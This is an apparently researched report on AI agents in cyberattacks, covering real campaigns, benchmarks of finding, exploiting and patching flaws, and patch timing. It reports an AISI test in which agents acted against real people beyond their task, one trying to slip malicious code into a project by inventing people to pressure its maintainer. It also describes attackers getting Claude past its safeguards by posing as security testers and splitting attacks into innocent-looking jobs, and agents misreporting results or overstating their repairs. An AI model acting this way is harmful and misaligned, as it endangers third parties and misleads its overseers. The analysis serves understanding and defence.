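In July 2026, agents in one of these tests acted against real people or organisations. AISI's *Incident Report* covers 122 runs of a hacking exercise with seven models, which had internet access so that they could download tools. Agents took 19 such actions across ten runs, 17 by Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 and two by GPT-5.6 Sol. In the worst case, an agent tried to get malicious code into a real open-source project and invented several people to pressure the maintainer into accepting it. The maintainer refused,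 and AISI found no resulting harm.

The attempt adds little to the evidence about skill, since it failed and was detected because of its unusual traffic. It matters more as evidence that an agent may do harm nobody asked for, because the agent's task was only to solve the exercise. In some runs, a mistake in the instructions made the exercise look impossible to solve without going outside it, but agents also behaved this way in runs where they had everything they needed. AISI couldn't establish when the agent understood that it was dealing with real people, or how far it believed that they were part of the test.

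## When did attackers start using such agents on real victims?

Criminals and spies had been using similar agents on real victims for about a year by the time AISI's test agents acted against outsiders in July 2026. The first well-documented case became public in summer 2025, when one criminal used Claude in an extortion campaign against at least 17 organisations. A person directed that attack closely, but over the following year attackers handed more and more of the work to agents. In September 2026, hundreds of agents broke into servers at 395 organisations in about two days.

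### An extortionist with a coding agent

The criminal used Claude Code, which can run commands as well as write programs. According to Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2025), Claude Code scouted for targets, collected passwords and got into networks. The targets included health-care providers, emergency services, and government and religious institutions. The criminal also let Claude choose which data to steal, decide how much to demand based on stolen financial records, and write the ransom notes. Some demands exceeded $500,000. Unlike most ransomware gangs, the criminal didn't encrypt anything and only threatened to publish the data.

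Anthropic can monitor how Claude is used, so it could study the attacker's requests, which are usually better evidence than traces in a victim's network. The ransom note in the announcement is weaker evidence because Anthropic's staff wrote it as an illustration. Anthropic later dated its findings to June 2025 and said that people were still very much directing the operation, which started from compromised remote-access accounts. Even so, an agent had worked its way through the networks of unwilling victims by June 2025 at the latest, which meets the third level of maturity, real-world use.

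### Thirty targets and a few successes

In mid-September 2025 Anthropic detected a second campaign, which it attributes to a Chinese state-sponsored group it calls GTG-1002. Over the next ten days Anthropic mapped the operation and banned accounts. According to its report *Disrupting the first reported AI-orchestrated cyber espionage campaign* (2025), the group targeted about 30 organisations, including large technology companies, financial institutions, chemical manufacturers and government agencies. Anthropic confirmed a handful of break-ins.

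People picked the targets and persuaded Claude to take part by pretending to work for security firms that were testing defences. Their software split each attack into small technical jobs that looked legitimate individually, and gave them to several copies of Claude. The copies mapped networks, found ways in, tried stolen passwords, moved between machines and sorted the stolen data by intelligence value. A person approved the step from scouting to attacking, the use of stolen passwords to go further, and the final choice of what to take. In some cases the group seems to have passed its access to other teams afterwards.

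Claude reported passwords that didn't work and presented public information as important discoveries, so the attackers had to check everything it told them. Anthropic considered this an obstacle to fully autonomous attacks. The same weakness had been wasting the time of curl's maintainers all year.

### What the 80–90% measures

Anthropic estimated that Claude did 80–90% of the tactical work and people did the rest. It based the estimate on the volume, speed and pattern of requests, which arrived at several per second. No person could type that fast, so software must have been running the operation from moment to moment. The percentage is harder to interpret because it depends on what one counts. In Anthropic's example of a break-in, Claude worked for one to four hours and a person for two to ten minutes. In its example of a data theft, Claude worked for two to six hours and a person for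 five to twenty minutes. The human share of the time was only about 3–5%, but those minutes included the decision to attack, and the hours exclude any time people spent building the system.

Several security experts doubted the account when it appeared. Dan Tentler of the security firm Phobos Group told the technology news site Ars Technica that he refused to believe attackers could get models to do things nobody else could. Kevin Beaumont, a British researcher, complained that Anthropic had published no indicators of compromise, which are technical traces (such as network addresses) that let other defenders check whether they have encountered the same attacker. One press headline collected by the AI Incident Database read that the campaign "still required a ton of human work". Anthropic also corrected its first announcement, which gave the attack's speed as thousands of requests per second.

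Much of this criticism is compatible with what Anthropic wrote. The company acknowledged that the group relied overwhelmingly on ordinary open-source hacking tools, that few attacks succeeded, and that people made the important decisions. The missing indicators are a better objection, because without them nobody outside the company could confirm the story. Anthropic's next big report on misuse, ten months later, included indicators for several newer campaigns, which was the closest it came to a reply. Tentler's objection is much weaker since then, because investigators with no stake in Claude have described agents doing similar work on real networks.

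### Mixed results in spring 2026

For some months afterwards, most attackers seem to have used AI more modestly. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (February 2026), a regular report on attackers' use of AI, still described mainly productivity gains, such as faster scouting and malware writing.

The May edition reported that Google Threat Intelligence Group had found a zero-day exploit that it believed criminals had developed with AI, the first such case it knew of. The exploit bypassed the second step of the login in a popular open-source tool for managing computers, though an attacker still needed a valid password. Google had no record of anyone asking a model for the exploit and based its belief on the style of the code, which had long explanatory comments, a tidy textbook layout and a severity score that the model had apparently made up.

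Those features are good evidence that AI wrote the script, but weaker evidence that AI found the flaw. Google was highly confident that AI had helped with both, partly because the flaw was a mistaken assumption in the program's logic. Language models are better at noticing such mistakes than fuzzers, which mostly look for crashes. The criminals planned to use the exploit on many victims at once, but Google warned the software's maker and may have stopped them in time. The case shows that attackers could get new exploits from AI, but not that an agent broke into anything.

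Agents did more in a theft that Mandiant, Google's incident-response company, traced to a criminal who was probably after money. The criminal first broke into one organisation's cloud systems, then combined an AI coding chatbot there with a prompt, instructions for agents and prepared playbooks that specified what to look for. The agents scanned for credentials and collected thousands of them in under six hours, solving technical problems without help. Their traffic came from the victim's own addresses, so it looked legitimate. SiliconANGLE's *Google says attackers used AI agents to steal credentials* (2026) reports that Google had still not seen a fully autonomous series of attacks on real targets by September.

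### An agent that exposed its owner

Unit 42, the research team of the security company Palo Alto Networks, found the logs of a less successful agent from that spring after the agent accidentally opened its owner's entire home folder to the internet. The logs give a more detailed view of how autonomously agents worked at the time. The owner, a Chinese-speaking hacker, sent instructions through the messaging app Telegram to the agent, which ran on a DeepSeek model.

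In a session from May 7, 2026, Unit 42 found no instruction from the owner after the initial task. The agent chose a recently published flaw, located 84 systems running the affected product, and identified one with a vulnerable version. The attack failed because of how that system was set up. The agent judged the product not worth more effort, compared ten other product families by how widely they were used, and looked for serious flaws with public exploits. It settled on a product with 25,209 installations in China and found three vulnerable versions in a sample of about 100. The exploit needed a web form that was open to anyone. One of the three systems had forms, but they all required a login. The agent scanned more than 50 other systems and found no open form.

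The same hacker did much better by hand, stealing data from three organisations and running commands on 11 other systems. There were signs that a coding agent had helped with some of those exploits, but no logs to confirm it. Unit 42 writes that the agent failed only narrowly, because targets with weaker settings would have been vulnerable. That may be true, but a login is a common obstacle. The agent was much better at deciding where to look and when to give up than at getting in.

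The case also shows why counts of AI attacks should be treated with caution. The OECD's *Chinese Hacker Uses DeepSeek AI for Autonomous Cyberattacks* (2026) classes it as an incident in which AI led to harm and gives an AI-generated justification. But Unit 42 could confirm harm only from the manual attacks.

### Spies, extortionists and students

Other attackers were having more success with their agents. Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (September 2026) described operations that the company had disrupted since December 2025. Anthropic wrote that GTG-1002's way of working had spread to every class of attacker it investigated.

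A Russian-speaking spy, whom Anthropic links to the state-backed group Midnight Blizzard, targeted more than 20 organisations, mostly in Ukraine and elsewhere in Europe. Agents ran much of the phishing and sorted hundreds of gigabytes of stolen data. When a security product detected the group's malware, agents changed and rebuilt it until the product no longer detected it. The human operator stepped in mainly to adjust the agents' instructions. The spy took more than 300,000 national identity records from a government technology authority in one North African country.

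Some of the criminals were apparently affiliates of ShinyHunters, a group known for stealing data and demanding payment to keep it private. One of them broke into a software provider and used that access to take data belonging to about 200 of its customers. The same affiliate collected login tokens for more than 40 companies in about 34 hours, with agents doing nearly all of the work. Another break-in went from one stolen token to full control of a victim's cloud systems in about three hours.

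Anthropic also describes a Chinese-speaking group, including two undergraduates, that targeted roughly 50 organisations. Its agents kept searching for new flaws in security products while their operators were away. A lone French-speaking activist attacked European political parties and media for a month using access to Claude stolen from other customers, and took about 140,000 records from a platform for managing political campaigns. Both cases illustrate an argument Guru, Moix and Klein (2026) had already made in *Mapping AI-enabled cyber threats*, that an attacker's technical sophistication is no longer a good guide to the danger.

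In most of these operations, people still set the targets and reviewed the agents' results. None of the attackers used Anthropic's strongest models, Mythos and Fable, so older and weaker models were evidently enough to cause serious harm. These cases don't show how common such attacks were. Anthropic says it selected the most notable and novel ones, and Martin (2026), in *Anthropic caught Russia-linked spies using Claude in hacking operations*, notes that the company gave no overall figures for misuse.

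### 440 print servers in two days

The most detailed account of a large attack comes from GreyNoise, which doesn't develop the models involved. The company runs a network of sensors that attract attackers so that it can study them. It had been following one attacker's server since early July 2026, and at the end of August it saw the attacker use that server against PaperCut, software that schools and companies use to manage printing. The attacker, probably a Russian speaker, ran a DeepSeek model inside Codex, OpenAI's coding agent.

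| Time (UTC) | Event |
|---|---|
| August 27 | PaperCut publishes its security advisory |
| August 31, 14:44 | The attacker sets up a workspace and downloads the software from before and after the patch |
| 16:04 | The attacker receives a request for permission to continue |
| 18:39 | First break-in, at a victim in Australia |
| 21:00 | Full control of that victim's network |
| September 1, 08:30 | Agents begin the mass campaign |
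| 23:12 | More than 223 servers broken into |
| September 2, 15:45 | Last break-in of the campaign |

The attacker went from an empty workspace to a real victim in just under four hours. The AI compared the patched and unpatched versions of the software to find what had changed, then developed exploits and tested them, partly on a practice network the attacker had built. Meanwhile, it compiled a list of about a thousand possible targets. Once the main campaign began, hundreds of agents working in parallel got into 11 organisations in the first 26 seconds and 78 in the first hour. When a bug interrupted the collection of passwords, the system fixed it automatically.

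The total came to at least 440 servers in 48 countries, belonging to 395 organisations that GreyNoise could name and some that it couldn't. Nearly half of the servers were in education, probably because so many schools use PaperCut. The patch was only a few days old and many owners hadn't installed it, which is normal. The agents hadn't discovered the flaws themselves. Riley (2026) reports in *Google says an AI framework turned security patches into exploits* that other attackers had already exploited them as zero-days in late August, and that security researchers had used language models to produce working exploits within a day of disclosure.

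Breaking into one server does not give an attacker control of the whole network. GreyNoise saw the attacker gain full control of the *domain*, the system that manages an organisation's accounts and permissions, at only 12 victims. (Its breakdown by country lists none of the 12 in Australia, so the first victim may be a thirteenth.) Those 12 are about 3% of the named organisations, but that is not the agents' success rate, because the attacker left many victims alone for days after the first break-in and nobody knows how many of the others the agents seriously tried to take over. The successful takeovers took between five and 144 minutes, and one at a high school in the United States took seven. Ordinary protection sometimes helped. A commercial firewall stopped the attack on at least one target, and one of the agents' methods worked only where the victim had left much older flaws unpatched.

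The attacker seems to have supervised the agents, but their targets didn't always match the instructions. The AI's request for permission came about 80 minutes into the work, and within five minutes it was building its next tool, so presumably somebody was watching and said yes. The attacker had also kept a list from earlier campaigns of 28 countries to avoid, including Russia and China. The agents broke into 20 servers in eight of those countries, including nine servers in South Africa and five in Brazil. GreyNoise thinks the agents strayed from their instructions but doesn't know why. Another possible explanation is that the free database the attacker used to work out which country each address was in had some of them wrong.

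The model that carried out this attack came from a developer whose models anyone can download, and OpenAI's models weren't involved, so restrictions on American models would not have stopped it.

### From patch to attack without a person

On November 16, 2026, Google reported a system that seemed to operate without human approval. Google's investigators called it exploit_agent and found it on a server that the attackers had left exposed. The system linked several agents and language models. It continuously compared popular web software before and after each patch, worked out what flaw the patch had fixed, wrote an exploit and used it automatically. The same server held victims' data, mostly from French media, entertainment and education websites.

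Otto (2026), in *Google says Russian-speaking hackers ran the first fully automated AI cyberattack*, describes it as an attack run by AI with no human involved at any stage. But the sentence he quotes from Google says only that attackers had managed "to fully automate vulnerability discovery and exploitation without a human in the loop". An intrusion continues after exploitation, with steps such as spreading through the network and taking data. The server held scripts for some of those steps, and for removing rival attackers' back doors, but that doesn't prove the agents ran them unaided. A person had also set the system up. A comment in Russian told that person to enter access keys "right here, not in the chat", which sounds like something a chatbot would write for its user, so the attackers may have had AI build the system as well.

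Google believed this was the first such case it had seen, and two months earlier it had said there were none. The attackers may have built the system before then, since investigators learned of it only through the exposed server. Google also noted that such systems leave noisy traces when they run unsupervised, which makes them easier to detect.

### How much people still did

The main cases differ most in what was left for people to do.

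| Case | What people did | Victims | How it became known |
|---|---|---|---|
| Extortion, found June 2025 | Directed the agent | At least 17 organisations targeted | Anthropic studied use of its model |
| GTG-1002, September 2025 | Chose targets, approved the main steps | A handful out of about 30 targets | Anthropic studied use of its model |
| Credential theft, spring 2026 | Broke in first and set up the agents | Thousands of credentials taken | Mandiant investigated |
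| DeepSeek operator, May 2026 | Gave the agent a task, then succeeded by hand | None by the agent | The agent exposed its owner's files |
| PaperCut, August to September 2026 | Prepared the campaign, gave permission | 395 named organisations | GreyNoise followed the attacker's server |
| exploit_agent, reported November 2026 | Set the system up | Mostly French websites | The attackers left a server exposed |

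People went from handling individual steps to making only the main decisions, and then to doing only the preparation, but the change wasn't steady. The Russian spy and the ShinyHunters affiliates were active in the same months as the DeepSeek operator, whose agent made no progress without help. Less human involvement also doesn't always mean a more capable attack. GTG-1002's operators approved each major step and reached government agencies, while exploit_agent attacked websites through flaws that already had patches.

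This also explains why three different attacks can each be called the first autonomous one. Anthropic used the phrase for GTG-1002, though it said people had only "largely" stayed out of it. Google applied it to an automated system for exploiting patched flaws. Booz Allen dated the first such attack to July 2026, when there was an intrusion at the AI company Hugging Face. PBS's *AI agents are hacking systems without any input from humans* reports that this intrusion had no human attacker.

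### When use reached scale

Attackers were using such agents on real victims by June 2025, and could have started earlier without anyone noticing. If only attacks in which the agent did most of the work count, the date is September 2025. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2025), which reported in November 2025 that attackers were using malware with AI built in, doesn't change these dates. It came later, and malware that queries a model to change its own behaviour isn't an agent carrying out an intrusion.

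Attackers were therefore using agents on real victims more than a year before any model could reliably take over a well-protected test network. Criminals can make use of less capable agents because they can choose weak targets and help the agent when it gets stuck.

The clearest case of attackers using such agents on a large scale is the PaperCut campaign, which dates to September 1, 2026. Later that month, *Autonomous AI agent hit Spanish firm with vulnerability scans* (Fadilpašić, 2026) described an agent that had got into a Spanish company's files. In October, The Hacker News published *CyberStrikeAI Uses 44 AI Agents to Automate Hacking Operations Against Japan Targets* (2026), and Beinsure, a trade site, reported that agents had breached more than 100 companies, some for about $50 each.

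In late November, three governments also reported attacks by AI agents. Switzerland's cybersecurity agency confirmed its first five, according to The Hacker News' *Switzerland Confirms AI-Assisted Cyberattacks Breached Critical Infrastructure Operators* (2026). Four succeeded, including two against critical infrastructure operators that caused no major disruption. Italy's incident-response team had observed agents break into a large number of systems within hours. Britain's NCSC reported a "marked rise" since September the same week. These agencies have no product to sell, and they independently described much the same pattern.

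It is harder to say whether agents have reached the fourth level of maturity, a measurable effect at scale. The best available count comes from *AI Hacking Incidents* (2026), a public database of attacks in which someone has reported or credibly suspected AI use.

| Year | Reported incidents | AI carried out attack work itself | Share |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2024 | 27 | 0 | 0% |
| 2025 | 80 | 13 | 16% |
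| 2026, to November 17 | 177 | 79 | 45% |

The rise from 13 to 79 is large, and the share of attacks in which AI only assisted a person has fallen. But the database counts published reports, and companies and journalists were looking much harder for such attacks in 2026. Only 57 of its 289 incidents were reported by two or more independent publishers. The database also records the PaperCut campaign and a single faked phone call as the same kind of entry, so it can't show how many victims there were.

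Google recorded 22 zero-days under attack in August 2026, compared with 11 per month earlier in the year and an average of eight per month in 2025. This is a real increase in attacks on unknown flaws, but the count doesn't separate AI's contribution from other causes, and most of the agents described above used flaws that already had patches.

The evidence on speed is stronger. An attacker who breaks into 11 organisations in 26 seconds is working faster than any group of people could, and Mandiant, Anthropic and GreyNoise each documented intrusions that took minutes or hours. Agents therefore probably began to have an effect at scale in autumn 2026, mainly by making attacks faster. Showing that break-ins have also become more frequent would require counting the victims of attacks with and without AI over more than three months.

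## Is the same model better at finding, exploiting or fixing flaws?

The earlier sections compare different models at different times. DARPA's finalists used models available in summer 2025, while the agents that took over AISI's best-protected network ran on models from more than a year later. The gap between those dates therefore partly reflects general improvement in language models. Testing the same model on both exploiting and fixing flaws removes most of this problem. If it fixes more flaws than it exploits, the difference must come from the tasks themselves or from the tools and scoring, which turn out to explain a lot of it.

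### Attack and defence in the same match

*Cybersecurity AI* (Balassone, Mayoral-Vilches and colleagues, October 2025) reports on 23 matches on Hack The Box, a platform where people practise hacking. The platform had closed these contests in June, before the paper was published. In each 15-minute match, two teams received identical machines with security flaws. Each team ran one agent to break into the other team's machine and another to protect its own. All the agents used Claude Sonnet 4.

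The attacking agent gained access for 13 of the 46 teams, while the defending agent patched at least one flaw for 25. If the two jobs were equally hard, a gap this large would appear by chance in about one such study in fifty. But patching one flaw is a loose definition of defence, so Balassone and colleagues also tried two stricter ones.

| What counts as success | Teams, out of 46 | Share |
|---|---|---|
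| Attack: getting into the other machine | 13 | 28.3% |
| Defence: patching at least one flaw | 25 | 54.3% |
| Defence: also keeping all services running | 11 | 23.9% |
| Defence: also keeping the attacker out throughout | 7 | 15.2% |

More than half of the defenders' successes disappeared once the agents also had to keep services running. The agents often changed settings unrelated to the flaw, such as those for remote login.

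The differences between the attackers' 28.3% and the defenders' two stricter scores could be due to chance. Balassone and colleagues describe this as near-parity, which is too strong a claim for 46 results. On the strictest score, the data are compatible with attackers doing anywhere from about 4 percentage points worse than defenders to 30 points better.

Nobody broke into 33 of the machines, or 72%. By that count, defence looks better than it does on any of the scores in the table. But only seven of the 33 also had a patch and uninterrupted service, so much of that safety came from weak attacks. Depending on the measure, defenders in the same 23 matches were far ahead, level or possibly behind.

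The conditions weren't equal either. Defenders had full administrator access to their own machine, while attackers started with only a network address and had little time for a multi-stage attack. People sometimes had to redirect the agents. Balassone also works for Alias Robotics, which develops the agent software used in the matches, and the paper urges defenders to adopt that software.

### Forty flaws with a price

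*BountyBench* (Zhang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) sets separate tasks for finding, exploiting and patching the same real flaws. It uses 40 flaws from 25 open-source systems, and each flaw had earned a reward of between $10 and $30,485. One was in Lunary, a platform for AI developers, where users could delete another organisation's projects because the code never checked who owned them.

In the finding task, an agent gets the code, a running copy of the system and any logins it needs, and has to find and demonstrate a flaw. In the exploiting task, it also gets the original bug report and a specific goal, in this case deleting a project. In the patching task, it gets details of the flaw and has to change the code so that a prepared exploit fails and the system still passes its other checks. For Lunary, adding one condition to one line was enough to fix the flaw.

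Eight agents had up to three attempts at each task. The five below include two models that ran in more than one harness.

| Agent | Found | Exploited | Patched | Rewards for finding | Rewards for patching |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI's Codex with o3 | 12.5% | 47.5% | 90% | $3,720 | $14,152 |
| OpenAI's Codex with o4-mini | 5% | 32.5% | 90% | $2,400 | $14,422 |
| Claude Code with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 57.5% | 87.5% | $1,350 | $13,862 |
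| Researchers' harness with Claude 3.7 Sonnet | 5% | 67.5% | 60% | $1,025 | $11,285 |
| Researchers' harness with o3 | 0% | 37.5% | 35% | $0 | $3,216 |

In the commercial coding agents, the models were much better at patching than at exploiting. In the researchers' own harness, Claude was slightly better at exploiting and o3 was about equally good at both. Zhang and colleagues suggest that the commercial agents' tools for reading and editing files help with patches but not necessarily with exploits. Some of the models' apparent skill at patching may therefore come from software built for programmers. Codex with o3 also refused to continue about 14% of the time for safety reasons. If most of those refusals were in attack tasks, its exploiting score understates what the model could do.

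All eight agents together earned $69,508 in rewards for patching and $9,700 for finding, but these totals count a flaw once for each agent that succeeded on it. No single agent earned even half of the $30,485 reward for the most valuable flaw, so the agents that scored 90% apparently still missed it. Exploiting has no dollar figure because a reward reflects what a company pays for a report and is a poor guide to what a thief could gain.

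### Does it help to know where the flaw is?

Patching may look easy only because someone has already located the flaw. *CyberGym-E2E* (Shi, Rheem and colleagues, 2026) tests agents on the whole job, from finding a flaw to patching it, using 920 real flaws from 139 projects. The median project has about 613,000 lines of code, and the median fix changes seven. Agents were good at writing patches but had trouble finding and triggering flaws, which lowered their overall scores. Zhuo and colleagues likewise noted that agents did better at patching short functions than at triggering flaws in large projects, but those tasks differ in the amount of code as well as the kind of work.

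Hints also help attackers. When Zhang and colleagues told the agents only the general type of weakness to look for, the total value of the flaws the agents found rose from $9,700 to $18,705. The exploiting task is essentially the finding task with the full bug report added, and with that report, the success rate of Claude 3.7 Sonnet in the researchers' harness rose from 5% to 67.5%.

The objection is valid for the comparison between finding and patching, but it can't explain the difference between exploiting and patching in the same test, because agents had the flaw's details in both tasks. Whether the hint is unfair also depends on whose job the test represents. A maintainer with a good report knows where to look, and so does a criminal who exploits an n-day. The PaperCut attacker's agents, for example, had worked out the flaw from the patch. Someone searching their own code for unknown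 flaws doesn't have that information.

In November 2026, Gonzalez-Pumariega, Jagannath and colleagues tested this last job with current models in *CWE-bench*. They planted new flaws in real open-source projects to create 250 tasks. The agent receives the code and a description of the threats the software should withstand, but is not told the type, location or number of flaws. It has an hour to find and repair them, and it passes only if the prepared exploits fail and the software's existing functions still work.

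Claude Opus 5.5 did best, succeeding in 67.1% of single attempts. GPT-6 Astra succeeded in 64.2%, and DeepSeek V4.1 Flash in 57.6% at about four cents per attempt. These results suggest that not knowing a flaw's location is a much smaller obstacle than it was in spring 2025, when the best agent found one flaw in eight. However, the flaws and scoring were different, so comparing the results doesn't measure the improvement exactly. Opus 5.5 also solved 79.2% of the tasks at least once in four attempts, but a maintainer with four different patches would need a way to tell which one was right.

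### When attackers and defenders get the same hints

*Does AI Help Cyber Attackers or Defenders?* (Heldt, Turk and colleagues, October 2026) comes closest to an equal comparison. Three agents attacked and repaired the same 209 published memory flaws, with the same crash report for both jobs. An attack only had to trigger the flaw visibly, which is much less than taking control of the program. A repair had to compile and stop the attack from working.

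| Model | Attacked | Repaired | Repair minus attack |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.3-Codex | 161 | 175 | +6.7 points |
| GPT-5.5 | 201 | 178 | −11.0 points |
| Claude Opus 4.7 | 167 | 120 | −22.5 points |

Only the two leads for attack are too large to put down to chance. The models in the first two rows ran in the same harness. The newer one, GPT-5.5, attacked 40 more flaws than GPT-5.3-Codex but repaired only three more, even though repair still had room to improve. Agents did score higher at repair than at attack in both sets of encryption problems and in two of the five programs whose flaws had no published solution. They scored higher at attack in the other three programs.

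These numbers probably overstate how well the models repair flaws. Running an attack shows whether it works, as Gonzalez-Pumariega and colleagues point out, but a patch that passes its tests may still be wrong. When Heldt and colleagues tried further exploits after a defender had stopped the original one, at least one succeeded in 92 of 524 tests (18%), though some of those tests were of unfinished work. The agents also judged their own repairs poorly. They described 12 repairs on the unpublished flaws as complete, but nine of these received less than full marks.

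In another experiment, attackers could read each patch and respond to it, and they won 115 of 117 rounds. Attackers also won whenever the patch broke the program, so the score doesn't measure only successful attacks. Many rounds continued the same session, so they weren't 117 independent trials.

The same problem affects the earlier scores. Zhang and colleagues tested each patch against one prepared exploit and acknowledge that some patches may not fully remove the flaw. If Claude Code's patches were wrong as often as those in the laboratory tests after DARPA's contest (20 of 53), its patching score would fall from 87.5% to about 54%, slightly below its 57.5% for exploiting. This is only a rough illustration because the two tests used different flaws and models, but a plausible error rate could reverse the result.

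### From two exploits to 181

Work on Firefox suggests that a model's ability to find flaws can develop faster than its ability to exploit them. *Partnering with Mozilla to improve Firefox's security* (Ben Asher, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reported on March 6 that Claude Opus 4.6 had found 22 vulnerabilities in the browser in two weeks, 14 of which Mozilla rated high severity. The researchers then asked the model to turn the flaws it had found into exploits that could read and write a file on the target machine. Several hundred attempts, which cost about $4,000, produced two working exploits. Both worked only because the test left out some of the browser's defences, including the *sandbox*, which limits what an attacker can reach after taking over part of the browser.

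Ben Asher and colleagues concluded that the model was far better at finding and fixing flaws than at exploiting them, which gave defenders the advantage, but they thought this was unlikely to last long. On April 7, 32 days later, Carlini, Cheng and colleagues (2026) reported in *Assessing Claude Mythos Preview’s cybersecurity capabilities* that Mythos Preview had produced 181 working exploits in the same kind of test and gained partial control in another 29 cases. Their results came from the past month, so Anthropic may already have had some idea of what Mythos Preview could do when it made its prediction.

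Many of the 181 exploits used the same flaws. In Mythos Preview's system card, a report on the model's testing, Anthropic says it turned the experiment into 250 trials, five for each of 50 groups of crashes. If the 181 successes came from these trials, as seems likely, the success rate was 72%, compared with 1% or less for Opus 4.6. Almost every successful trial relied on the same two flaws, whichever crash it started from. In total, Mythos Preview could exploit four different flaws and Opus 4.6 could exploit one. The high number of exploits therefore mostly reflects how reliably Mythos Preview could recognise and use the best flaws available.

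Finding flaws improved too, but by less. Carlini and colleagues ran both models once on each of roughly 7,000 places where open-source programs accept input. Opus 4.6 caused some 250 to 275 crashes of the two mildest kinds, and Mythos Preview caused 595. Mythos Preview also gained full control of the program in ten cases, compared with none for Opus 4.6. *Measuring LLMs’ ability to develop exploits* (Cheng, Lucas and colleagues, 2026) reports that successes on the exploit benchmark ExploitGym rose from 15 to 157. Anthropic hadn't specifically trained Mythos Preview to write exploits. Carlini and colleagues attribute the ability to general progress in coding, reasoning and working independently, which they say also made the model better at patching.

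### Is there a fixed order?

The Firefox results suggest that models learn to find flaws before they learn to exploit them. Results from tests on *smart contracts*, blockchain programs that hold and move money, conflict. In February 2026, OpenAI and two partners released EVMbench, in which the best agent found 45.6% of the flaws but exploited 72.2% of a selected set. They concluded that finding flaws was the main difficulty.

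In *Re-Evaluating EVMBench*, Peng, Wu and Zhou (2026) repeated the test in March with 22 real thefts that had happened after the models' release, so the models couldn't have seen them in training. The best agent found 65% of the flaws, but no agent carried out a profitable attack in 110 attempts. The agents had no hints, which had raised one agent's exploiting score in the original test from 65.2% to 95.7%. In May, Cheng and colleagues reported that Mythos Preview had exploited all 12 recent contracts in a different simulation, and that weaker models had exploited some of them. The agents' failure to profit in March therefore probably reflects a strict test as well as a lack of skill.

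Whether models learn to find flaws before they can exploit them seems to depend on the software. Triggering the Lunary flaw is nearly the same as exploiting it, since triggering it deletes somebody else's project. After crashing a browser, an attacker still has to get past several layers of protection. Exploiting should therefore lag behind finding mainly in well-protected software. For such software, the lag was about a year and a half, from Big Sleep's first find in autumn 2024 to Mythos Preview's exploits in April 2026.

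Where fixing falls in the order also depends on how strictly the patches are tested. By spring 2025, agents could write patches that passed basic checks, before they were much good at finding flaws. In late 2026, the best models can already write browser exploits, but agents still seem to fail much of the time at writing patches that also withstand a determined attacker.

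## Why do attackers often move before a fix is installed?

A correct patch protects a system only after it is installed. Publishing the patch also helps attackers by showing them where the flaw is, and some attackers strike before it is published. Both problems are older than language models, but agents have shortened the time defenders have to react.

### What a patch gives away

The patch for the image library in the first section adds one line, the missing size check. Anyone who compares the two versions sees the new line and can infer what the old version lets through. This saves the attacker a great deal of searching, since a typical fix in Shi and colleagues' benchmark changed only a few lines of a very large program. The attacker still has to write an exploit, which may be hard.

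If the software's maker publishes only the compiled program, the comparison takes more skill, though specialists have done it for decades. Agents now do it too, as in the PaperCut campaign and the automated system that Google found in November 2026. An attacker has to do this work only once to produce an exploit that may work on every unpatched machine, while defenders have to install the patch on each machine.

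Maintainers can't avoid the problem by staying quiet, because users need the new version and a reason to install it quickly. Some projects therefore announce when a security release will come but not what it will fix. The Hacker News reported that in May 2026 the makers of Drupal, software for running websites, asked site owners to set aside time for an update because "exploits might be developed within hours or days". Owners who did so could at least start updating at the same time as attackers started working on an exploit.

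### An average below zero

Mandiant's yearly *M-Trends* report tracks the average time from the release of a patch to the first known exploitation of the flaw. The average was 63 days in 2018, according to Help Net Security's *Attackers are handing off access in 22 seconds, Mandiant finds*. It was −1 day in 2024, according to AlgeriaTech News, meaning that exploitation came a day before the patch on average. Google Cloud's *Announcing M-Trends 2026* gives an estimate of −7 days for 2025.

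A negative average means that exploitation began, on average, before the patch came out, but a few long, secret campaigns can pull the average below zero even when most patches come first. For example, if attackers first exploit four flaws 1, 3, 6 and 12 days after their patches and a fifth 57 days before its patch, the average is (1 + 3 + 6 + 12 − 57) / 5 = −7 days. Espionage groups probably run some of these long campaigns. Google Cloud's *M-Trends 2026* discusses the falling average together with groups that target routers and similar devices, which usually lack the monitoring found on ordinary computers. The average also leaves out flaws that nobody exploited, and it depends on dates of first exploitation, which are often unreliable.

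Agents can't have caused most of the 70-day fall, because 64 days of it had happened by 2024, before the earliest well-documented break-ins by an agent in June 2025. Simpler uses of AI may have contributed a little by then, but attackers were evidently getting faster, or relying more on zero-days, without agents.

The measure records only the first exploitation, so it also leaves out how many attackers arrive later. Help Net Security reports that at least two groups exploited a flaw in Microsoft's SharePoint Server before its patch in July 2025, and three more did so afterwards. The average counts this flaw as exploited before the patch, but installing the patch promptly could still have stopped more than half of the known groups.

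### Forty-three days

Organisations are taking longer to install fixes. Verizon, the American telecoms company, publishes a yearly study of data breaches, and the 2026 edition covers about 13,000 organisations. It tracks vulnerabilities that CISA, the US cybersecurity agency, lists as known to be exploited, which owners have strong reason to fix. According to Help Net Security's *Verizon DBIR* (2026), the median time to patch one fully rose from 32 days to 43 in a year, and the share fully fixed fell from 38% to 26%. The data predate the surge in attackers' use of AI to research flaws, so that surge can't explain the decline.

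*Inside the 2026 Verizon DBIR* (Abbasi, 2026) explains that the security company Qualys supplied more than a billion repair records for this analysis, covering four yearly editions. If organisations fully fixed only 26% of the flaws, they can't have fully fixed half of them within 43 days, so the 26% and the 43-day median must count different things. The median may leave out unfinished repairs, in which case it understates the delay. It is also close to the 45 days needed to fix half of vulnerable machines in the 2015 figures cited earlier. The methods differ, but there is little sign of progress over a decade.

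The speed of installation affects how many machines an early attack can reach. Suppose half of the remaining unpatched machines receive the patch every *h* days. After *t* days, the share still open to attack is 2^(−*t*/*h*). The mass attack on PaperCut servers began five days after the company's advisory. On day 5, about 89% of machines would still be unpatched if *h* were 30, compared with about 31% if *h* were 3.

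Under the same assumption, if attacks begin *a* days after the patch, a machine is exposed for about 1.44*h* × 2^(−*a*/*h*) days on average. If they begin a week before the patch, every machine is exposed for those seven days and then for another 1.44*h* days on average.

| | Half of the rest patched every 30 days | Half of the rest patched every 3 days |
|---|---|---|
| Machines still open on day 5 | 89% | 31% |
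| Average exposure if attacks begin on day 5 | 39 days | 1.4 days |
| Average exposure if attacks begin 7 days before the patch | 50 days | 11 days |

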